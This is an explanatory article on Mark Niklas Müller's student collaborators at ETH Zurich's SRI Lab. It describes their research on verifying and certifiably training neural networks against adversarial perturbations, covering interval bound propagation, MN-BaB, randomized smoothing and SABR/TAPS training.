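# Mark Niklas Müller's student collaborators at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab and where their research went

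## Müller, the SRI Lab and the problem of proving robustness

Mark Niklas Müller is a machine learning researcher known for work on mathematical proofs that a neural network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. He did most of this work in Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, first as a doctoral student and then as a postdoctoral researcher. He is now chief technology officer of LogicStar AI, a start-up that builds code agents to fix bugs. He did much of his research with people earlier in their careers. Claudio Ferrari, Miklós Horváth, Franziska Eckert, Mustafa Zeqiri, Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca, Jasper Dekoninck and Niels Mündler between them co-wrote 15 of the 26 papers on his publication list.

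Müller came to the field from aerospace engineering. According to his SRI Lab page, he earned a bachelor's degree (2014–2018) and a master's degree (2018–2020) at the University of Stuttgart, both with the award for the best degree in the subject, and spent a year on placement as an aerodynamicist with the Mercedes Formula One team. He arrived at ETH in September 2019 as a visiting student, while still enrolled in Stuttgart. The SRI Lab's *thesis topics* page lists him among its past master's thesis students, so he entered the group the same way as most of his later collaborators. His doctorate ran from January 2021 to April 2024, and the bibliographic entry *Mark Niklas Müller* lists his thesis as *Training and Certification of Neural Networks with Guarantees*. He then stayed on as a postdoc, and the SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* page lists him in that post and at LogicStar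 AI at the same time.

Müller writes on his lab page that he led the group's research on certification and certified training "for the last two years", including two collaborations with industry. The description probably dates from 2023, since the same passage refers to a workshop held that year as "this year". His other activities are consistent with this role. He was the lead organizer of that workshop, on formal verification of machine learning, and he co-organized the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which teams submit software that checks whether neural networks meet given specifications.

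Müller joined a line of research that others had started. The SRI Lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* page lists certification papers from 2018 onward, beginning with AI2, a system by Timon Gehr and others. AI2 applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. This program analysis technique computes a set guaranteed to contain everything a program can do, without running the program on every input. By the time Müller began his doctorate, the lab had also published work on bounding several neurons jointly and on training networks with provable defences. Singh, a former doctoral student of the lab, and co-authors (2025) describe in a monograph how the results of such an analysis can be used to check a finished network or guide its training. Müller's joint work on robustness covered both uses.

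### Students and supervision

Students who want to write a master's thesis at the lab apply to Vechev, the formal adviser. The lab's doctoral students also recruit students themselves. On his SRI Lab page, for instance, Mündler invites students with a background in programming languages and formal methods to contact him about a project or thesis. Doctoral students in ETH's electrical engineering department can also propose projects independently and recruit master's students to work on them, according to *Supervision* (2025), a page by a researcher there. A thesis there takes six months of full-time work.

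It would therefore have been normal for Müller to guide theses from day to day. His lab page has the heading "Supervised students", but that alone doesn't establish that he supervised any particular collaborator. The SRI Lab's list of past theses includes seven of the eight collaborators (all but Balauca) and gives their next positions, but it has no column for supervisors and doesn't link theses to papers. The lab says many of its master's theses have led to publications at leading conferences, so some of the joint papers probably began as theses.

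The order of authors also suggests that Müller guided the work, but does not prove it. On 11 of the 15 joint papers, the junior collaborator comes first, Müller second and Vechev last, as one would expect if Müller had guided the work and Vechev had headed the group. But Marc Fischer, who had also moved from a master's thesis to a doctorate at the lab, co-wrote nine of the 15 and could have guided some of them instead. Mao's personal page thanks Vechev and several earlier mentors by name, but not Müller. This omission is weak evidence, since Mao and Müller wrote five papers together. The record firmly supports only that Müller collaborated with all eight.

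They held the following positions during the joint work. The years are publication years from Müller's list, and some of the papers circulated earlier as preprints.

| Collaborator | Position at the time | Joint papers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudio Ferrari | Master's student, ETH | 1, on complete verification | 2022 |
| Miklós Horváth | Master's student, ETH | 3, on smoothing | 2022 |
| Franziska Eckert | Master's student, ETH | 1, on certified training | 2023 |
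| Mustafa Zeqiri | Master's student, ETH | 1, on neural differential equations | 2023 |
| Yuhao Mao | Master's student, then doctoral student, ETH | 5, on certified training, relaxations and smoothing | 2023–2025 |
| Stefan Balauca | Doctoral student, INSAIT, Sofia | 1, on certified training (also with Mao) | 2025 |
| Jasper Dekoninck | Master's student, then doctoral student, ETH | 2, on data contamination | 2024 |
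| Niels Mündler | Research associate, then doctoral student, ETH | 2, on code agents | 2024, 2026 |

The lab's list of theses and the timing of the papers suggest that Ferrari, Horváth and Zeqiri were master's students. The evidence is clearer for Eckert, whose student e-mail address appears on the title page of *Certified Training* (2022), by Müller, Eckert and colleagues. Mao's CV dates his master's degree from September 2021 to July 2023, and he began his doctorate under Vechev in September 2023, during the collaboration. Mündler finished his master's degree in December 2023, before his first paper with Müller appeared.

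According to his profile, Stefan Balauca has been a doctoral student since October 2023 at INSAIT, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology at Sofia University. He is not an ETH student, though Vechev supervises him and several of his co-authors worked in Zurich. His earlier degrees are from Iași in Romania.

### What a robustness proof has to show

An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Training the network on such examples often helps against known attacks, but a stronger attack may still succeed. In a blog post on one of Horváth's papers, the SRI Lab says the reason to seek proofs is that researchers have repeatedly broken defences based only on heuristics.

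The property to be proved has an exact definition. Let *h* be the network, *x* an input and *t* its correct class. In the formulation of Müller and colleagues, *h* is adversarially robust at *x* if

argmaxⱼ *h*(*x′*)ⱼ = *t* for every *x′* with ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation radius ε is the largest change that the claim covers, measured in a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others, while under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. If *y*ᵢ is the score of class *i* and *t* is the correct class, the network is robust at *x* exactly when *y*ᵢ − *y*ₜ is below zero for every wrong class *i* and every allowed input. A verifier therefore usually computes an upper bound on each difference and checks whether it is negative.

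Standard accuracy is the percentage of unchanged test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test inputs for which a verifier has proved that the network classifies them correctly under every allowed change. Certified accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the unchanged input is itself one of the allowed inputs.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, the best available attack finds adversarial examples for 200 of these, and a verifier proves robustness for 500. Standard accuracy is then 80% and certified accuracy 50%. The true share of robust inputs is between 50% and 60%, because 100 images remain undecided. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the radius as well as the network, so a low figure may be due to either the network or the verifier. A better verifier can settle more of the undecided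 images, and different training can make the network robust on more inputs and the proofs easier to find. Ferrari worked with Müller on verification, and Eckert, Zeqiri, Mao and Balauca mainly on training.

Verifiers fall into two classes according to what happens when a proof fails. Both are sound, meaning they never certify an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. An incomplete verifier computes a convex relaxation, a simpler convex set that contains every output the network can produce for the allowed inputs. If the whole set is safe, so is the network. If part of the set is unsafe, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce those outputs or the simplification introduced them, so it returns no answer.

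A complete verifier always reaches a decision if given enough time. The usual method is branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases until it can prove or refute each one. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns max(0, *x*). It is linear on either side of zero, so the verifier splits on the sign of a neuron's input and can treat the neuron as linear in each case. With *n* neurons whose input sign is undecided, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is over a million for 20 neurons.

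According to the abstract of Ferrari and Müller's paper in the ETH Research Collection, tight relaxations capture how neurons depend on each other but give up completeness, while branch-and-bound is complete but becomes less effective as networks grow. Their verifier, MN-BaB, combined the two. Horváth's work with Müller mostly used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the vote to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

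### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), also called the Box relaxation, is the coarsest relaxation in common use. It keeps only a minimum and a maximum for each neuron. These bounds form a box with sides parallel to the axes, described by a centre *c* and a vector of radii δ. At the input, *c* is the original image and every entry of δ is ε. IBP then propagates the box through the network one layer at a time.

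For a linear layer that computes *Wx* + *b*, the rule is

new centre = *Wc* + *b*, new radius = |*W*|δ,

where |*W*| is the matrix *W* with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because each input can deviate in either direction. In the worst case every input moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest, so the contributions add up and never cancel.

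For a ReLU layer, the verifier applies the function to both ends of each interval, so [*l*, *u*] becomes [max(0, *l*), max(0, *u*)]. The new centre is half the sum of the new ends, and the new radius is half their difference. For example, an interval from −1 to 3 becomes one from 0 to 3, with centre 1.5 and radius 1.5. After the last layer, the verifier reads off the upper bounds on the score differences. This takes little more computation than running the network, and the bounds are always valid. However, they may be very loose, even for a network with two neurons.

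Let the input *x* be a number between 0 and 1. Two neurons compute *z*₁ = ReLU(*x*) and *z*₂ = ReLU(*x*). The network counts as safe if *z*₁ − *z*₂ − 0.5 is below zero for every input. Since *z*₁ and *z*₂ are always equal, the value is always −0.5, and the network is safe.

IBP starts with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first linear layer copies the input to both neurons, so each has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, or the interval [0, 1]. The ReLUs change nothing, because no value is negative. The last layer has the weights 1 and −1 and the constant −0.5. The output's centre is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is correct. Its computed radius is |1| × 0.5 + |−1| × 0.5 = 1, but the true radius is 0. IBP therefore bounds the output between −1.5 and +0.5. The proof fails because the upper bound is above zero.

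The error comes from treating the two neurons as independent. The pairs (*z*₁, *z*₂) that the network can produce form the diagonal of a square, but IBP replaces the diagonal with the whole square. The bound of +0.5 comes from the corner where *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, which would require *x* to be 1 and 0 at once. A relaxation that keeps track of both neurons being equal to *x* gives *x* − *x* − 0.5 = −0.5 directly.

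Splitting the input also works here. Splitting on the signs of the ReLUs doesn't help, because both are already on their linear side. Dividing the range of *x* into pieces of width *w* gives an IBP bound of *w* − 0.5 on each piece. Two halves give a bound of 0, but the proof needs a bound below zero. Four quarters give −0.25, which completes the proof.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a small network that has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The true maximum of the score difference is −0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP can only prove a maximum of at most 0.6. In larger networks the boxes grow quickly. The same paper reports that most linear and convolutional layers in its experiments enlarged the radius 10 to 100 times, while a ReLU layer shrinks a very large box by about half. With three linear layers at the bottom of that range and two ReLU layers between them,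 the radius would grow by a factor of 250. Some of this growth is real, since a linear layer can stretch its input, but some is error, because each further layer starts from the whole box, including the parts that no input can reach.

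## Verification and randomized smoothing with Ferrari and Horváth, from 2021

IBP treats all neurons as independent. More precise relaxations track how each neuron depends on the input, but most of them approximate each activation function separately, which also loses information. Suppose the two neurons from the earlier example, *z*₁ = ReLU(*x*) and *z*₂ = ReLU(*x*), now receive an *x* between −1 and 1. The network is again safe if *z*₁ − *z*₂ − 0.5 is below zero, and the true value is always −0.5. The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU on this range is the triangle *z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *x*, *z* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2. At *x* = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle includes every value from 0 to 0.5. A verifier that relaxes each neuron this way must allow for *z*₁ = 0.5 and *z*₂ = 0 together, so its upper bound on *z*₁ − *z*₂ − 0.5 is exactly 0, and the proof fails because the bound is not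 below zero.

One way to repair this is to add the multi-neuron constraint *z*₁ = *z*₂, which rules out the impossible combination and gives the exact bound. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with almost the same network. Another is to split on the sign of *x*, since both neurons equal *x* in one case and 0 in the other. Müller's work with Ferrari combined multi-neuron constraints with splitting.

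### From PRIMA to MN-BaB

The multi-neuron constraints came from *PRIMA*, an earlier verifier that Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) published at the programming languages conference POPL in 2022. The best convex relaxation of a layer would cover all its neurons jointly, but the computation required grows exponentially with their number. PRIMA instead forms overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. For each group, it encloses the possible inputs in a polytope with at most 3ᵏ − 1 faces, where *k* is the group size (26 faces for three neurons). It cuts this polytope where the ReLUs switch from one linear piece to the other, bounds each part, and merges the parts into joint constraints on the group's inputs and outputs. It then imposes the constraints from all groups at once.

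The merging step is a convex hull problem, which is NP-hard in general. PRIMA solves it approximately in polynomial time, so it can handle up to 100 times as many groups as earlier multi-neuron methods. According to the 2021 version, PRIMA verifies up to 14% more images than existing verifiers on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks. However, PRIMA is incomplete, which means it can fail to prove a property that holds.

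Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, placed these constraints inside a complete verifier, MN-BaB. It writes the property to be proved as *f*(*x*) > 0, where *f* can be the margin by which the correct class beats another one. After an adversarial attack has failed to find a counterexample, the verifier repeats four steps:

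1. **Bound.** Starting from the output, it replaces each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the layer before, until it has a bound *a*·*x* + *c* in terms of the input alone. For an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε around *x*₀, the smallest value of this expression is *a*·*x*₀ − ε‖*a*‖₁ + *c*.
2. **Choose.** If the bound isn't above zero, it picks an unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input may be positive or negative.
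3. **Split.** It creates two subproblems, one with the neuron's input at or above zero and one with it at or below zero.
4. **Prune.** It closes every subproblem whose lower bound is above zero. If it finds an input with *f*(*x*) < 0, it stops, because the property is false.

The multi-neuron constraints enter in the first step. Each has the form *g* ≤ 0, and MN-BaB adds γ*g*, with γ ≥ 0, to the expression it minimizes. Since *g* is never positive for values the network can produce, the bound can't exceed the true minimum for any choice of γ, so the verifier can search for a good γ by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

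The values of γ also help with the second step. A constraint with a large γ strongly affects the bound, so MN-BaB scores each neuron by the bound's total sensitivity to the constraints that neuron appears in. It then divides the score by the expected amount of computation for the split. Splits in later layers take less computation because the bounds for earlier layers stay the same.

In the worst case, MN-BaB splits every unstable ReLU. The network is then linear in each remaining case and the bounds can be made exact, so the verifier is complete. In practice it has to stop long before that, because each level of splits can double the number of cases. A tree 20 levels deep can have about a thousand times as many end cases as one 10 levels deep. Tighter bounds that settle the cases at level 10 instead of level 20 can therefore save time even if each bound takes a hundred times as long to compute,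 though real trees are less regular than this.

Ferrari and colleagues tested the components on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The radius was 1/255, one brightness step per colour value, and the time limit was 600 seconds per image. The two networks, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, had the same architecture, but B had stronger adversarial training. The table gives the number of images verified and the mean time per image.

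| Method | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron bounds, no splitting | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| Multi-neuron bounds, no splitting | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| Single-neuron bounds, standard splitting | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| Multi-neuron bounds, standard splitting | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| The same, choosing neurons by constraint sensitivity | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
| The same, adjusted for cost (full MN-BaB) | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |
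| Most that could be robust, given known attacks | 75 | 71 |

The full system verified 31% more images than standard branch-and-bound on ResNet6-A and 10% more on ResNet6-B, according to ETH SRI's blog post on the verifier. The figures in the paper's text are 20% and 6%, because its baseline already includes the cost adjustment. The multi-neuron constraints account for only five of the 13 additional images on ResNet6-A and two of the six on ResNet6-B. They had a much larger effect on the search itself, cutting the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude, and the new way of choosing neurons cut it by another one to two. Much of this reduction doesn't show in the averages, because they include images that hit the time limit under every method.

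MN-BaB's advantage depended on the network. On ResNet8-A, a larger network, it verified 23 of 100 images, compared with 18 for β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier. The paper's headline gain of 28% comes from this result, though up to 70 of the images could have been robust. On the smallest networks, MN-BaB did slightly worse than an older tool that combined PRIMA with an exact solver. In its post, ETH SRI argues that most established benchmarks, including those of VNN-COMP, use networks that are very small or trained to be easy to verify. Müller and Eckert later used MN-BaB to certify networks trained in this way.

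### The limits of convex relaxations

Two later theory papers help explain why a verifier might need both joint constraints and splitting. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions a ReLU network can compute in a way that lets a given relaxation find exact bounds on every input box. With a suitable network, IBP is exact for every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable, the triangle relaxation also for every convex one, and multi-neuron relaxations for all piecewise linear functions of one variable.

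Single-neuron relaxations fail on a very simple function of two variables, max(*x*, *y*), which equals *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation of this network gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(*x*, *y*) has exact triangle bounds on all boxes. Since the triangle is the tightest single-neuron relaxation, the result covers all the others. A multi-neuron relaxation of *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*) does give 1.

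Mao and colleagues then showed that multi-neuron relaxations are also limited, even when they treat all neurons in a layer jointly and optimally. The outputs a layer can reach often form a non-convex set, and a convex relaxation fills in the gaps. In one of their examples, the first layers can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |*u*₁ − 1| + |*u*₂ − 1|. Its true minimum is 1, but its value at the midpoint is 0, so the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. The result also holds for relaxations that span several layers at once, as long as they cover only a fixed fraction of the network. Mao and colleagues also formalized their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

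Dividing the input region into convex pieces that remain convex polytopes through every layer makes the best layerwise relaxation exact on each piece. Under the paper's stopping rules, this relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer.

This supports the design of MN-BaB, in which splitting provides completeness and the multi-neuron constraints reduce the number of splits. But the theorem concerns an ideal relaxation of whole layers, while MN-BaB uses looser constraints on small groups of neurons and optimizes them approximately, so the evidence that MN-BaB itself needs fewer cases is the experiment on ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B. MN-BaB applies its multi-neuron bounds to every subproblem, so Mao and colleagues are wrong to write that all existing branch-and-bound methods bound their subproblems with single-neuron relaxations.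 Work on combining splitting with multi-neuron constraints continues, for instance in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

### Smoothing with ensembles

Even good deterministic verifiers struggle with large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior, and so it also works on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It turns a base classifier *F* into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that *F* predicts most often when the input carries random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability *p* > 0.5, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within the ℓ2 radius

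*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so the usual procedure runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the class and on another 100,000 to find a lower bound on *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence. If this bound is not above 0.5, the classifier abstains. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and each certificate takes a lot of computation.

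Horváth's first paper with Müller aimed to increase *p*. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, averaged the class scores of several networks that differed only in their random seed. Consider the margin between the score of the correct class and that of its closest rival. Averaging leaves the expected margin unchanged, but reduces its variance under noise to

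(1 + ζ(*k* − 1)) / *k*

of the original value, where *k* is the number of networks and ζ the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, ten networks reduce the variance to 55%. Suppose the margin is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and, for a single network, a standard deviation of 1. Then it is positive 84% of the time, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.50. For the ensemble, the standard deviation falls to 0.74, the probability rises to 91% and the radius to 0.67. The formula also suggests why small ensembles capture most of the benefit: the variance can never fall below ζ times its original value.

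Taking more noisy samples from one network doesn't have this effect, because it only improves the estimate of the same *p*. In the paper's model of one CIFAR-10 input, an ensemble of 50 networks increased the expected radius by 191%, while 50 times as many samples from one network increased it by 28%.

Horváth and colleagues report that ensembles of three to ten networks raised the average certified radius (ACR) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by 5% to 21% over their best member. ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. The largest gain was for networks trained simply on noisy images, from 0.535 to 0.648 on CIFAR-10. For networks trained with adversarial noise, the detailed results show a gain of about 3%, which is below the range in the summary.

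The paper also reports up to 55 times fewer samples with a separate technique. If the user fixes the radius in advance, the procedure can start with 100 noisy copies and move on to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only while the result remains uncertain. It uses a stricter confidence level at each stage to account for the repeated tests. The technique also reduces the number of samples for single networks, by a factor of up to 34.

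### ACES and decision stumps

Smoothing usually lowers standard accuracy. In *Robust and Accurate* (2022), Horváth, Müller and colleagues addressed this with ACES, a system that sends each input to one of two networks. Müller had earlier used the same idea with deterministic proofs. ACES uses a smoothed network where its predictions are confident under noise, and an ordinary, more accurate network elsewhere. Inputs that go to the ordinary network get no guarantee. For the others, the selection must also be robust, so the certified radius is the smaller of the selector's and the classifier's. On ImageNet, one setting reached 80.0% standard accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The smoothed network alone had 57.2% and 42.2%, and the ordinary one had 83.4% standard accuracy and no certificates. Changing a threshold moves the system between these extremes without retraining.

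The third joint paper, *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), removed the sampling for ensembles of decision stumps. Each stump compares a single feature of the input with a threshold and returns one of two values. The algorithm groups the stumps by feature. Because the noise on each feature is independent, so are the groups' outputs, and the algorithm can add up their distributions one feature at a time. It rounds the stumps' values to a grid, typically of 100 steps, to keep the number of possible totals small. This gives the exact probability *p* for the rounded model, and therefore a deterministic guarantee. Certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took around 1.2 seconds in total. The method also covers tables that mix numbers and categories, and it raised certified accuracy up to fourfold on established benchmarks.

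### The case against average certified radius

Müller later helped to discredit average certified radius (ACR), the measure the ensemble paper had used for its main result. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Müller and Vechev, starts from a classifier that always returns the same class. Noise never changes its answer, so *p* = 1 for every input, and only the number of samples limits the radius it can certify. With enough samples, its ACR exceeds any chosen value, even though it misclassifies every input from the other classes.

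With two equally common classes and σ = 1, a constant classifier can have a higher ACR than a useful one that is right on every input with *p* = 0.9. The constant classifier leads 0.565 to 0.544 with 50 samples, trails 0.750 to 0.756 with 100, and leads 0.913 to 0.909 with 200. It stays ahead with more samples, and at the usual 100,000 it scores about 1.9, while the useful classifier can't exceed 1.28.

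This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods had lowered accuracy on hard inputs compared with plain training on noisy images. Sun's team exploited this weakness of ACR by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, they obtained a record ACR of 0.760, but the smoothed classifier got only 59.3% of unchanged images right, compared with 68.7% with plain noise training.

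Their survey lists the ensemble paper as one of seven that claimed the state of the art based on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The detailed CIFAR-10 results fit this, since different ensembles lead at small, medium and large radii. The ensemble with the highest ACR, 0.756, was also slightly less accurate on unchanged images than a single network with plain noise training (65.0% against 65.8%). Its record ACR is therefore poor evidence that it was the most robust classifier overall.

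The evidence that averaging networks helps is much less affected, because Horváth and colleagues also reported certified accuracy at eight radii. For two of the three training methods, the ensemble of ten beat the single network at all eight. With plain noise training, for example, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 22.0% to 29.8%. For the third method, the ensemble was behind at two radii by 0.2 percentage points, or one image out of 500. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing how often *p* exceeds each level above 0.5. With σ and the number of samples fixed, certified accuracy at each radius measures the same thing, so the ensembles for the first two methods also do better on this comparison at the radii reported. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress, especially at large radii.

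They also recommended treating the noise level as a variable. A small σ gives better accuracy at small radii, while a large σ makes large radii possible, so any single value is a compromise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used a second smoothed model to set σ for each input. They proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant around the input, and smoothing the second model guarantees this with high probability. As in ACES, the final radius is the smaller of the radii for the choice and the classification. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, certified accuracy was 15.6% to 20.0% higher in relative terms than with earlier input-dependent methods, and the method required about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. Müller is not an author, but the paper lists his 2021 work on routing inputs between networks as a precursor.

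## Certified training with Eckert, Zeqiri, Mao and Balauca, from 2022

A verifier can only prove robustness that a network already has, so certified training brings the bounds into the training process. For each training image, it computes an upper bound *u*ᵢ on the score difference *y*ᵢ − *y*ₜ for every wrong class *i*, over all allowed inputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce

ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(*u*ᵢ)).

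This is the usual training loss, computed with worst-case scores instead of the actual ones. By 2022, researchers had repeatedly found that tighter relaxations produced worse networks, even though they estimate the worst case more accurately.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They trained the same small network with different relaxations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and certified every version with MN-BaB. At radius 0.1, IBP training gave a certified accuracy of 91.23%. DeepPoly, a much tighter relaxation that bounds neurons by linear functions, gave 90.04%. At radius 0.3 the gap was much wider, with 77.23% for IBP and 66.69% for DeepPoly.

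IBP training had its own weakness, low standard accuracy. Because the boxes are so loose, the loss overstates how much harm perturbations can do, and training makes the network insensitive to details it needs for classification.

### SABR

Müller and Eckert kept IBP but applied it to a much smaller box. Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), starts with an attack on each training image *x*. The attack begins at a random point in the allowed region, repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss, and clips each result back into the region. SABR then draws a box of radius τ = λε around the adversarial example, where λ is a fixed ratio between 0 and 1. Adversarial examples often lie near the edge of the region, where part of the box would stick out, so SABR moves the centre to within ε − τ of *x* in every dimension. It then propagates the box through the network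 with IBP and computes the loss from the resulting bounds. SABR is ordinary IBP training when λ = 1 and becomes adversarial training as λ approaches 0.

In the two-neuron example, a box of radius τ gives an output centre of −0.5 and an output radius of 2τ, so the upper bound is 2τ − 0.5. The full region has τ = 0.5, which gives the earlier bound of +0.5. With τ = 0.1 the bound is −0.3, much closer to the true value.

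The loss is unsound because the small box covers only part of the allowed region. If the attack misses the worst input, the loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A poor training loss can lower certified accuracy but can't produce a false certificate, because after training MN-BaB checks the network over the full radius ε, and its result depends only on the final weights.

Müller and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting each bound into a centre and a radius. The centre measures how well the network classifies the adversarial example, and the radius measures how far the bounds spread around it. A smaller box reduces the radius and leaves training freer to improve the centre. Under a condition that trained networks tend to meet, the average radius after a ReLU layer grows faster than the radius before it, so shrinking the box reduces the radius more than proportionally.

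On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, an average image activated 26.2% of the ReLUs in a network trained with IBP, 35.9% with SABR and 36.5% with adversarial training. But only 3.7% of the SABR network's ReLUs were unstable over the whole region, compared with 65.5% after adversarial training. This makes the SABR network far easier to verify with branch-and-bound.

At radius 2/255, SABR raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.84% with IBP to 79.24%, and certified accuracy from 52.85% to 62.84%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 48.94% to 52.38%, but certified accuracy rose only from 34.97% to 35.13%, or 16 more images out of 10,000. SortNet, an architecture with built-in limits on how fast its output can change, had a much higher certified accuracy than SABR at 8/255, 40.39%, but a lower one at 2/255, 56.94%.

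SABR also depended on progress in verification. As λ fell, a simple IBP check could certify fewer images, while MN-BaB at first certified more. Müller and colleagues caution that good benchmark results don't necessarily mean a network is robust enough for safety-critical use, and that SABR "could give practitioners a false sense of security".

### GAINS and TAPS

In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) extended certified training to neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), in which a network gives the rate at which a state changes and a numerical solver follows the state through time. Standard solvers choose each step size from an estimate of the current error, so a box of inputs can lead to infinitely many sequences of steps. The paper's system, GAINS, uses a solver that can only keep the step size, or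 multiply or divide it by a fixed whole number, which leaves finitely many sequences. GAINS then merges all sequences that reach the same time with the same step size. For *d* dimensions and an integration time *T*, this cuts the running time from O(exp(*d*) + exp(*T*)) to O(*d* + *T*² log² *T*). On 1,000 MNIST images at radius 0.1, GAINS reached 95.5% standard and 89.0% certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network reached 99.2% standard accuracy and withstood attacks on 95.4% of the images, but the verifier couldn't certify any of them.

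Mao's first method with Müller, TAPS, was again for ordinary networks. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) split the network into two parts. IBP propagates the full input region through the first part, which gives a box of intermediate values. For each wrong class, an attack then searches this box for the values that most favour that class over the correct one. IBP overestimates the worst case, and the attack underestimates it because it may miss the worst point, so the two errors partly cancel.

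The difficulty is in training both parts together. To improve the first part, training has to know how the loss changes when the edges of the box move. But the attack returns a single point, which has no well-defined derivative with respect to those edges. TAPS supplies one with a rule called the gradient connector. If one dimension of the box runs from *l* to *u* and the attack's point is at *z*, the derivative with respect to the lower edge is

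max(0, 1 − 2(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)),

and the rule for the upper edge mirrors it. In an interval from 0 to 1, a point at 0.1 passes 80% of its gradient to the lower edge and nothing to the upper one. COLT, an earlier method by Balunovic and Vechev, also attacked an intermediate region but had no such connection. It had to train the network in stages, which took almost two days for four layers.

On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs that is much harder than CIFAR-10, TAPS reached 20.82% certified accuracy at radius 1/255, compared with 20.46% for SABR and 17.87% for IBP. STAPS, which combines TAPS and SABR, reached 22.16%, which is the 22% reported in the paper's abstract.

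TAPS estimated the worst case much more precisely than IBP or SABR. The full method multiplies the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss, and on MNIST at radius 0.3 it reached a certified accuracy of 93.62%. Networks trained with the TAPS loss alone withstood attacks about as often, but their certified accuracy fell to 17.5% on the part of the test set that the verifier finished within two days. Training partly on the IBP loss, despite its less precise estimates, was evidently necessary to make the proofs feasible.

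### Why loose bounds train well

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, investigated what this pressure does to a network. They defined tightness as the width of the smallest box containing all true outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. For two linear layers with weight matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, the two widths are proportional to

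|*W*₂*W*₁| and |*W*₂||*W*₁|.

Positive and negative contributions can cancel only in the first expression. In the two-neuron example they cancel completely, so the tightness is 0.

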